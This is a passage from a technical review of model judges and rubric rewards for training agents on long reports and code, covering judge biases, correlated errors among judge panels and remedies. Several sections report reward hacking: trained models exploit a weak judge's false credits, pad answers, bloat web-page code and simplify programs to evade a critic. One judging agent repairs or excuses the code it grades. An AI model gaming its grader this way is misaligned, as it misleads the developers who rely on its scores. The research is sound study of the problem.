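A model's preference for its own output is a particular concern when one network serves as both agent and judge, as at DeepSeek. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues proposed that this preference arises because a model's own text is more predictable to it than other text, and it scores predictable text more highly. Ding and colleagues point out that training teaches a language model to produce text that is predictable to it, so the agent may tend to write what the judge favours, whatever the quality of the work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the usual size of the effect at 10% to 25%, in a table that mixes measured and expected values, while *Judging the Judges* found that judges did not consistently favour their own model family. Developers can use a judge from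 another family, provided the families have not become too similar.

Finally, judges tend to be lenient. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a model judge gave 30 reports an average of 4.48 out of 5, while doctoral students gave them 4.04. This is likely in part because a judge reading a single report has nothing better to compare it with. Adding 0.44 to every score would not harm training, because the advantage formula subtracts the group's mean. Leniency does harm training when good and mediocre work get similar high scores, or when work that should fail passes. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), smaller and open models often accept incorrect code. Remedies include giving the judge a reference report for comparison and, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests, letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the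 evidence for a verdict.

### What length changes

Researchers found most of these biases in judgments of short answers, which a judge can take in at once. In a long report or codebase, the evidence for one verdict may be spread across many places. To decide whether the hospital billing system ever charges a patient twice, a judge may have to work out how a function in one file, a database rule in another and a nightly job in a third work together, even though each can look correct by itself.

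A judge that reads only the report can see that a sentence has a citation, but not whether the cited page supports it. Du and colleagues therefore check citations separately. A model extracts each statement with the web address it cites and removes duplicates, a program downloads the page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. Google's research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, but about 19% of its citations failed the check. The check doesn't detect whether a supporting page is unreliable or whether the report omits a relevant study.

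In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice flaws in long work. They took reports by research agents and had a model rewrite one passage of each to introduce a specific fault, such as missing evidence or an unfaithful claim, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that each flaw was present in the new version and absent from the original. Fourteen judges then scored the two versions separately. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

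The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the original report above the flawed one in 47.5% of 200 pairs. In the rest, the flawed report tied or scored higher, and because ties counted as failures, a rate near 50% isn't equivalent to guessing. Results were similar for records of the agents' work, where the best judges succeeded 45.7% of the time on flawed reasoning and 54.5% on flawed tool use. Accuracy fell further when a judge had to pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven flawed versions, a task that resembles grading a group of attempts in training.

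One explanation is that a judge reading a whole report forms a general impression, in which a single bad passage counts for little. Judging passage by passage helped a great deal:

| Judge, using a rubric | Whole report | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% |

To get this gain, a developer who does not know where the flaws are must run the judge on every passage. Judging passages separately also makes some faults harder to detect, and whole-report judging was better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic. Neither method is well suited to finding an inconsistency between two distant passages, because a passage-by-passage judge never sees them together and a whole-report judge may overlook them.

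Judges also disagree most about the parts of a report that require judgment. *Autorubric* (2026) describes two judges that checked reports by research agents against 931 expert criteria. They disagreed on about 15% of the criteria that asked for lists or depth of coverage, and on 28% of those that asked for critical analysis. Only one judge found a statistically significant difference between the top two agents.

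### Scientific papers and whole repositories

A scientific paper describes work that the judge cannot see. Some automated research systems already use a model reviewer to choose which of their own papers to keep, and one, CycleResearcher, trains on its reviewer's scores. Ding and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that such reviewers can spot missing checklist items but write shallow critiques and overlook serious flaws that human referees catch. Several audits also found that model reviewers inflate the scores of papers written by language models.

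Better reading would solve only part of this problem, because papers often come without the material needed to verify them. Of the 24 research systems the survey examined, 20 (83%) had public code, but only 9 (38%) had public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. Only 9 had a documented method for checking that their findings were new. A judge with only the paper and the code cannot tell whether the agent reported a typical result or the best of fifty runs. In one experiment the survey describes, an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but a check verified none of them.

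There is less evidence on whole codebases, but some of it is encouraging. *ProjDevBench* (2026) compares a model's reviews of complete software projects with those of several human annotators. The model matched the annotators' majority verdict 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, on whether a project broke an explicit requirement. Its scores for qualities such as readability also correlated strongly with theirs. But explicit requirements specify what a judge should look for. The SQL database that passed every visible test and failed most of the held-out ones broke no obvious rule. To find its flaw by reading, a judge would have had to think of grouping the rows of a joined table and then trace that query through the code, whereas a judging agent could run such a query.

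### Older and newer judges

Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Sharma and colleagues used the same model along with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer judges are better, but how much better depends heavily on the task. The table compares a 2025 Google model with a 2026 Google model from a larger line. The first two rows come from Norman and colleagues and the third from Wang and colleagues.

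| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objectively correct answer (JudgeBench) | 80.4% | 96.4% |
| Matching people's preferences between chat answers (MT-Bench) | 82.5% | 84.9% |
| Scoring a report above a copy with a planted flaw | 24.5% | 32.5% |

Judges have nearly solved the first test but have barely improved on the second, perhaps because people disagree among themselves, which limits how closely any judge can match them. The third test has no such limit, because the flaw is definitely there, and it is the closest of the three to grading a long deliverable. The result dates from May 2026, so the latest judges may well do better. In *InsightPro*, stronger judges agreed more with experts, with correlations rising from 0.43 for the small Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. But the research ideas they judged are short, and studies of long reports have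 been slower to adopt new judges. As late as November 2026, *DRBench Pro* (2026) named Gemini 2.5 Pro the most reliable of the three judges it compared on 3,695 verdicts.

### Why voting does not remove shared errors

Taking the majority verdict of several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single judge.

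Real judges are somewhere in between. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

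These models are now old, but better models seem to make more of the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. However, the panel's majority was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%).

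The likely causes are overlapping training data and similar training methods, although neither study establishes this. Models also tend to make the same plausible mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

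When several models judge the same work, voting can often correct random errors, because these differ from judge to judge. In training, these errors are less dangerous than shared ones because an agent cannot learn to cause them. An agent can learn to exploit a weakness that all the judges share, and their unanimous approval will make the result look more trustworthy. Ding and colleagues argue that a judge gains real independence only from evidence the agent cannot write, such as an executed test or a new measurement. If a report gives the wrong capacity for a coal plant because many websites repeat the same error, three models may all find the number plausible, but the grid operator's register will show that it is wrong.

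## Rubrics and judging agents as a training reward

A judge's errors do more harm once an agent trains on the judge's scores, because the agent can learn to exploit those errors. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models on judges' scores and then assessed the models' work in another way.

### From a rubric to a reward

To turn a rubric into a reward, a developer gives each criterion a weight, and a model judge decides whether an attempt meets it. A program adds up the weights of the criteria the attempt met and divides by the total weight. If the weights are $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and each verdict $c_j$ is 1 or 0, the reward is

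$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If a rubric's only criterion is that the final answer matches the known one, the rubric gives an ordinary checkable reward. With more criteria, an attempt can earn partial credit.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, were among the first to train a model this way, with a separate rubric for every question. They used four weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid. Applied to two attempts at the report on replacing coal plants, a short rubric with these weights might work out as follows:

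| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct capacity of every coal plant | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Calculates costs correctly from its assumptions | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Compares at least three replacements | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains what would supply power in a windless week | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Discusses jobs in mining towns | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids counting any subsidy twice | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
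| **Reward** | 4.6 in total | 2.9/4.6 = 0.63 | 3.6/4.6 = 0.78 |

Developers often combine the rubric score with other rewards. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric has a weight of 0.5, format and citation quality 0.2 each, and use of search 0.1. Suppose both reports earn 0.9 for citations and full marks for search, but A earns 1 for format and B only 0.6. A's total is 0.795 and B's is 0.791. If these were the only two attempts in a group, the advantage formula would give A +1 and B −1, even though A got the costs wrong.

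A developer can avoid choosing weights by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

### Gains from training on rubrics

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 3,500 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the judge rated its answers during training without a rubric or a reference answer. It scored 31.7% when the judge had a good reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric that another model had derived from the reference answer. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the information in the reference answers. When a model wrote the rubrics without seeing the reference answers,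 the score was 32.0%. This result is the most relevant to long deliverables, which rarely have a reference answer.

The same judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, set the rewards and scored the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what that judge scores highly. In a separate experiment, training on rubrics for science questions also raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, by up to 7% (relative) over training on plain ratings. Those questions have known answers, so that gain cannot come from learning what the judge scores highly.

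*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method by treating rubric writing as a research task, in which an agent first searches for relevant facts and common mistakes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes another extension, an experiment that used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either type of reward alone.

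Rubric rewards can also work on coding, where tests offer an independent measure. Yao and colleagues stopped agents partway through fixing bugs, scored the unfinished work with a rubric, and trained on those scores. The resulting model solved 51.6% of the evaluation tasks, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on finished attempts and test results, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. Yet the rubric's ranking of two attempts agreed with the tests only about 60% to 65% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a noisy grader can train an agent well if the agent cannot learn to cause the grader's errors. But the tests contributed indirectly, because a stronger model had written each task's rubric by comparing earlier attempts that passed with ones that failed.

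### Satisfying the judge without meeting the criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) wrote the most detailed study of how this training goes wrong, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, as did Gunjal and colleagues, so the company that promotes rubric training also produced much of the evidence of its weaknesses.

They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria the judge had just started to credit. Three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against those criteria. The researchers counted a new credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it, so the true rates of wrong credit are probably higher.

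| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that were wrong during training | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten. By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong. Training led the model to the judge's errors much faster than chance would have. Models two and four times as large behaved similarly. With the strong judge, the share of wrong credits did not grow.

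On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so they did not show the decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause and found three causes of roughly equal size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a coal report might give the cost of each option when the criterion asked for cost and construction time. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic but not the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better judge makes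 the same kinds of mistakes less often.

Checking for exploitation with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They showed it the rubric, collected its answers, and compared how probable those answers were for the model with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the scores given by the stronger models peaked. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training.

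### Satisfying the criteria without improving the work

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse work if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained using the strong judge. The three frontier judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

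The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including certain content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that penalised something undesirable or required the judge to check whether a claim was true. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Listing every way a coal report could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention.

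The drop in quality may be smaller than these figures suggest. The judges without a rubric are also models, and Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges often reject a better answer once it is padded. Some of the preference for the original model may therefore reflect a bias against long answers. The strong-judge model's rising HealthBench score also points to some real improvement, though that benchmark's rubrics also mostly reward content. The researchers trained only one model in each setting. However, a bias against long answers would not explain why answers contained more incorrect claims.

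The Qwen Team also saw agents exploit length when it trained them to build web pages. Some judges used a rubric to score the code and screenshots, and *The Verification Horizon* reports that the agents learned to raise their scores by writing more and more styling and script code. A judge that clicked through the finished page did not reward the extra code, and training with this judge produced better pages at a stable length. The team also used it to select the best of four attempts for fine-tuning, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Rubric scores can therefore lead to work that people prefer, at least when the judge tests what the work does.

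Developers are trying several other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the agent doesn't train on one fixed rubric. The study also scores answers with a second, stronger judge from another model family to measure how much the training judge overrates them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a known bias to identify when an agent starts to exploit it and to test ways of detecting this from training records.

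### A critic that looks for the likeliest fault

Checking every requirement of a long deliverable would be expensive. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, called a critic, to find the requirement that an attempt is most likely to have failed. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The agent produces several attempts.
2. The critic reads each one and names a likely fault, such as a false statement or an input that would break a program.
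3. An outside check, such as looking up the fact or running the program on that input, determines whether the fault is real.
4. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the agent earns 0. Otherwise, the agent earns 1 and the critic earns 0.

An attempt meets every requirement only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If $R(a, c)$ is 1 when attempt $a$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 when it doesn't, the aim of training is

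$$\max_{\text{agent}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(a, c)\right]$$

The agent tries to raise this average and the critic tries to lower it. Suppose four of a report's 200 claims are false. Checking one claim at random finds a false one 2% of the time. A critic that picks a false claim 40% of the time would need far fewer checks to give the agent a useful reward.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight-sentence biographies, using Wikipedia to check facts. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks. Training on a fixed reward model, with no checks, reached only 72.3%. The reduction in checks was larger for eight-sentence biographies (5.7 times fewer) than for four-sentence ones (4.4 times fewer), which is encouraging for longer work.

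An earlier version of the paper, *RLAC* (2025), gives more detail on code. The method raised the average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6, while ordinary training on tests reached 55.9. It also ran 97.5% fewer tests than ordinary training. Much of that reduction came from using 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000, and the method also ran roughly a quarter as many tests per problem.

The critic also has to keep learning. When the researchers trained only the agent, the share of the critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. The agent had learned to avoid that critic's usual tests, sometimes by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs. When they trained the critic too, the share stayed above 39%. When a smaller model wrote biographies, its text was slightly more accurate with a fixed critic than with a trained one, but it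 achieved this by stating fewer facts.

The method depends most on the outside check. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones, the biographies became less accurate than before training. For the coal report, a program could check a plant's capacity against the grid operator's register. But if the critic called the argument for choosing gas over nuclear power weak, another model would have to decide whether the criticism was fair, and that model could be exploited like any other model judge.

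### A judging agent for whole repositories

The Qwen Team built a judging agent that can run the work it grades, for tasks in which an agent writes a whole code repository from a specification. The judge turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and tests the code, and reports the share of requirements met and an overall score, with 8 as the pass mark.

The team evaluated the judge on 104 tasks, each of which was to build a version of an existing project. For each task, the team collected up to four repositories by different models and ran the original project's tests on them. The main measure, *best-of-n accuracy*, is how often the repository the judge scored highest also did best on the tests. A judge guessing at random among four repositories would be right about a quarter of the time.

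The team's original instructions told the judge to review the code. The judge often only read it, or wrote a few simple tests, and so it passed plausible programs that did not work. Once it was running proper tests, it checked individual functions but missed repositories that could not even start. Sometimes it repaired the code it was supposed to grade, ran the tests already in the repository instead of writing its own, or explained away a failure. It also read so much code that it paid too little attention to the parts that mattered. The team revised the instructions to correct each fault in turn:

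| Version | Main change to the instructions | Best-of-n accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests as well as reading | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| 2 | Check that the whole program works | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| 3 | Do not repair or defend the code | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| 4 | Read only the code that is needed | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| 5 | Follow many more detailed rules | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) covers all pairs of repositories for the same task. A pair counts as +1 if the judge and the tests rank the two repositories in the same order, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if the judge gives both the same score.

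The team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help and that too many rules overwhelm the judge. The second claim is less well supported, because with about 100 tasks each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points, and the rank correlation barely changed between versions 4 and 5. The judge picked the best repository more often with version 4 than with version 1, but its choices fell short of the best available test score by a similar average amount (0.089 with version 4 and 0.086 with version 1) because its wrong choices missed by more.

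The team then gave version 4 to four models:

| Judge | Best-of-n accuracy | Rank correlation | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.052 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.054 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.087 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.579 would mean that Claude ranked about 79% of pairs correctly. That is much better than chance, but the repositories came from different models and the team chose them to differ in quality. Attempts by one agent in training would probably be harder to rank. Claude was also the most consistent, while Qwen 3.7 Plus's accuracy varied by about ten points between runs.

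The judges were less reliable at deciding whether a repository was good enough. The 139 repositories that Claude passed averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests, and the 30 it gave a 10 averaged 0.721. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst at ranking, but the repositories it passed averaged slightly higher than those Qwen 3.7 Plus passed (0.611 against 0.595). A developer therefore has to choose a judge based on how it will be used, since reinforcement learning needs correct rankings within a group, while selecting attempts for fine-tuning mainly requires the judge to reject bad work.

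### Fine-tuning on the judge's choices

The team tested whether the judge's verdicts could improve an agent. A strong Qwen model wrote repositories from specifications, which left 19,050 attempts after a program had removed those that were empty, malformed or timed out. The same strong model then judged the attempts. The team fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on the attempts that scored at least 8, and compared this with training on an equal number of random attempts and on all of them. The smaller model had scored 11.41 before training. (The smaller sets ran out at step 426, so their third score comes from there.)

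| Training attempts | Number | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's choice | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| Random choice | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| All | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

The model trained on attempts the judge chose finished 1.91 points above the one trained on randomly chosen attempts. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on random attempts raised the score by 10.2 points. The judge's advantage is also uncertain. The model trained on its choices scored lower than the random one at 150 steps, and the model trained on all attempts lost two points and then gained 3.6 between successive checkpoints, which suggests that scores fluctuate by more than 1.91 points.

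Training on everything produced the best result, 24.75, but took more computation. When attempts are plentiful, generating extra ones may help more than judging them. For long deliverables, each attempt takes a lot of resources, so a judge that makes better use of a limited number would be more valuable.

The judge selected these attempts only once, so the experiment does not show how reliable the judge would remain in reinforcement learning after an agent had trained on its verdicts. The agent in the Scale AI study had trained on the weak judge's verdicts in this way.

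The team measured the judge's accuracy against unit tests, but the judge is meant to grade work that lacks adequate tests, and its accuracy there is unknown. Correctly marking down code for security holes that the tests missed could even lower the judge's measured accuracy. To find out how accurate it is on such work, the team could have engineers grade a sample of repositories without seeing the test results, then compare the judge's grades with theirs.

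### Models trained to check work

The judges described so far are mostly general models following instructions, but a developer can also train a model to be a better grader. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained one at ByteDance to judge solutions to competition maths problems. They had a model solve each problem 16 times and used the known answers to label each solution right or wrong. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to judge the solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They left out problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because the second model could have learned to judge those by the difficulty of the problem alone.

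The checker's accuracy on 2024 AIME solutions rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and to 97.5% when it took a majority vote of many separate checks. On the 2025 problems, which the researchers had not used to select the final version, repeated checks reached 96.0%. The checker made the remaining errors consistently, so more checks would not remove them. Using the checker to choose among another model's solutions raised that model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 54.2% to 70.0%, with 16 times as much computation.

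A proof's soundness can't be judged from a final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a checker to predict the scores. But the checker could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws the checker reported were real. After they added the second model's verdicts to the checker's reward, the average quality of the checker's explanations, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores stayed as accurate as before.

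They then used the checker to train a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. The proof counted for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. If a proof deserved 0, the model could still earn 0.24 by admitting this and explaining why, but it earned nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. The model therefore had an incentive to look for faults and fix them before submitting.

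As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and the checker needed new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues ran the checker many times on each new proof and had the other model check any faults it reported. If the other model confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no run found a real fault, the proof received a 1. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these results, so the gains were not just higher scores from the checker.

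Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) used a similar reward in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* but dropped the part for self-assessment. Their system entered the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system accepts a proof only if two models approve it in all 16 of their checks. It estimated its own total at about 32, and a separate jury of models agreed. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. The error is small, but both sets of models made it on the same proofs, and the researchers attribute it to a shared blind spot.

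### Whether graders have kept pace

These systems show that graders can improve along with agents when developers work on both. General progress does not guarantee it. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 888 proofs by AI models at undergraduate and doctoral level. The table compares how well some models wrote proofs with how well they judged them:

| Model | Score for writing undergraduate proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
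|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best models at writing proofs, but it accepted most invalid ones, about as often as a much weaker model did. Models also frequently rejected a proof for the wrong reason. When a verdict counted only if the explanation was sound, the best model had a balanced score of 65.1 out of 100, which combines performance on valid and invalid proofs. The researchers deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge, so these models would do better on ordinary ones.

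Specialised training helped considerably. Kong and colleagues trained a small model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and accepted a proof only if the model approved it in each of eight separate checks. On other proofs, this grader reached a balanced score of 82.1 for verdicts alone and clearly outperformed GPT-5.5. Requiring eight approvals makes a grader reject more valid proofs as well as more flawed ones. If each check has a 40% chance of detecting a flaw and a 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof, eight independent checks will catch 98% of flawed proofs but also reject about a third of valid ones.

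In other fields, graders may not keep up with the models they grade, even on single facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which models' ability to produce answers seemed to outpace their ability to check them. In the Qwen results, newer judges did better than older ones on whole repositories, but the results do not show whether judges improved as fast as the agents they grade.

Training a specialised grader for long deliverables would also be harder than training one for proofs. A confirmed gap is enough to show that a proof is incomplete, and the proof itself contains everything the grader needs. Experts often disagree about long reports, so it would be less clear which scores the grader should learn to predict. Repeated checking would also take more computing. DeepSeek's system can read a competition proof 64 times, but a judging agent that spent an hour testing a billing system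 would need 64 hours of computing to test a single attempt that many times.

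## Long tasks built to have a checkable end

Developers can choose long tasks whose success a program can check, instead of building better graders for open-ended work. In most of these tasks, the agent has to rebuild existing software, reproduce a published study, improve a measured quantity or prove a formal statement.

### Rebuilding existing software

In a *reproduction task*, the agent rebuilds something that already exists, so the original can serve as the answer key. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, has 104 tasks made from open-source Python libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines. For each library, annotators wrote a document detailed enough for a programmer to reproduce the library without seeing its code. The documents average about 18,800 tokens.

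The designers tried to avoid tests that require a detail missing from the description, a problem OpenAI often found in SWE-bench. A program lists every function and class in the original, annotators describe each one, and an automated check looks for gaps. The designers also had agents attempt each task, and a senior engineer examined the failed tests to decide whether the agent or the document caused the failures.

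Suppose the original is a library that reads spreadsheet files and has 200 tests. The task would then work like this:

1. The agent receives the document and an empty folder. It does not see the tests.
2. It writes the library, checks it however it likes, and stops when it considers the work finished.
3. The grader copies the result into a clean container, in which the original library passes all 200 tests.
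4. The grader runs the tests. If 150 pass, the reward is 0.75.

In the first results, from December 2025, the best agent passed 40.2% of the tests on average, but no model passed every test for more than five of the 104 libraries. Without partial credit, nearly every attempt would have received a reward of zero. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 69.4% and Qwen3.8-Max averaged 55.9%, according to figures Qwen published with Qwen3.8-Max, its own model. Qwen blocked commands that download the original library, since an agent could otherwise install it instead of writing the code.

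In Mechanize's replication training, a grader can run the original program and the copy on any number of new inputs, which could make up for the shortage of tests that SpecBench has on its larger programs. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-line encryption tool. Random inputs suit such a tool because almost any input exercises its main code, but they would suit a hospital billing system less well, because random data would seldom include a patient with two insurers who changed rooms halfway through a stay.

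### Reproducing a published study

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to research by having agents repeat the experiments in 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications, and has to write all the code itself. It can search the web but may not use the original code. When it finishes, the grader copies its work to a clean machine and runs it there, which makes it harder to pass off copied numbers as results.

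A model judge then scores the attempt with a tree-shaped rubric. The top of the tree is the whole replication, which divides into the paper's main contributions and then into smaller parts, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest criteria. The judge marks each as met or not met, and every part above them gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

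One of the papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after an update. It claims that the forecasts get worse if one term is missing from the method. With simplified criteria and invented weights, the part of the rubric for this claim might come out as follows:

| Criterion | What it checks | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code can generate the model's predictions on the test set | Code | 1 | Yes |
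| The agent's script ran the method without the term in every setting and recorded the scores | Execution | 1 | Yes |
| The recorded scores show that the forecasts get worse without the term | Result | 2 | No |

This part scores 2/4 = 0.5. If it has twice the weight of the rest of the tree, and the rest scores 0.8, the attempt's reward is (2 × 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. The agent never sees the rubric and has to infer from the paper what to replicate.

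An author of each original paper helped write its rubric and clarified details the paper had left out. To measure the judge's accuracy, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand, which took tens of hours per paper. A judge using OpenAI's o3-mini model had an F1 of 0.83 against these human grades and cost $66 per attempt. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830. Both did better than the judges of research reports in Sharma and colleagues' study, probably in part because it is easier to tell whether a script recorded certain scores than whether a report explains something well.

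In the original experiments, the best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three people on each paper. In August 2026, Qwen reported scores of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5.

However, these scores come from a cheaper version of PaperBench, in which the grader never runs the code and the score depends entirely on a model judge that marks only the criteria about code. The right comparison is o1's 43.4% on that version in 2025. The improvement is still large, but the scores mean that the judge marked nearly all of those criteria as met, not that the experiments gave the right results. For o1, scores on the cheaper and full versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

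### Improving a measured quantity

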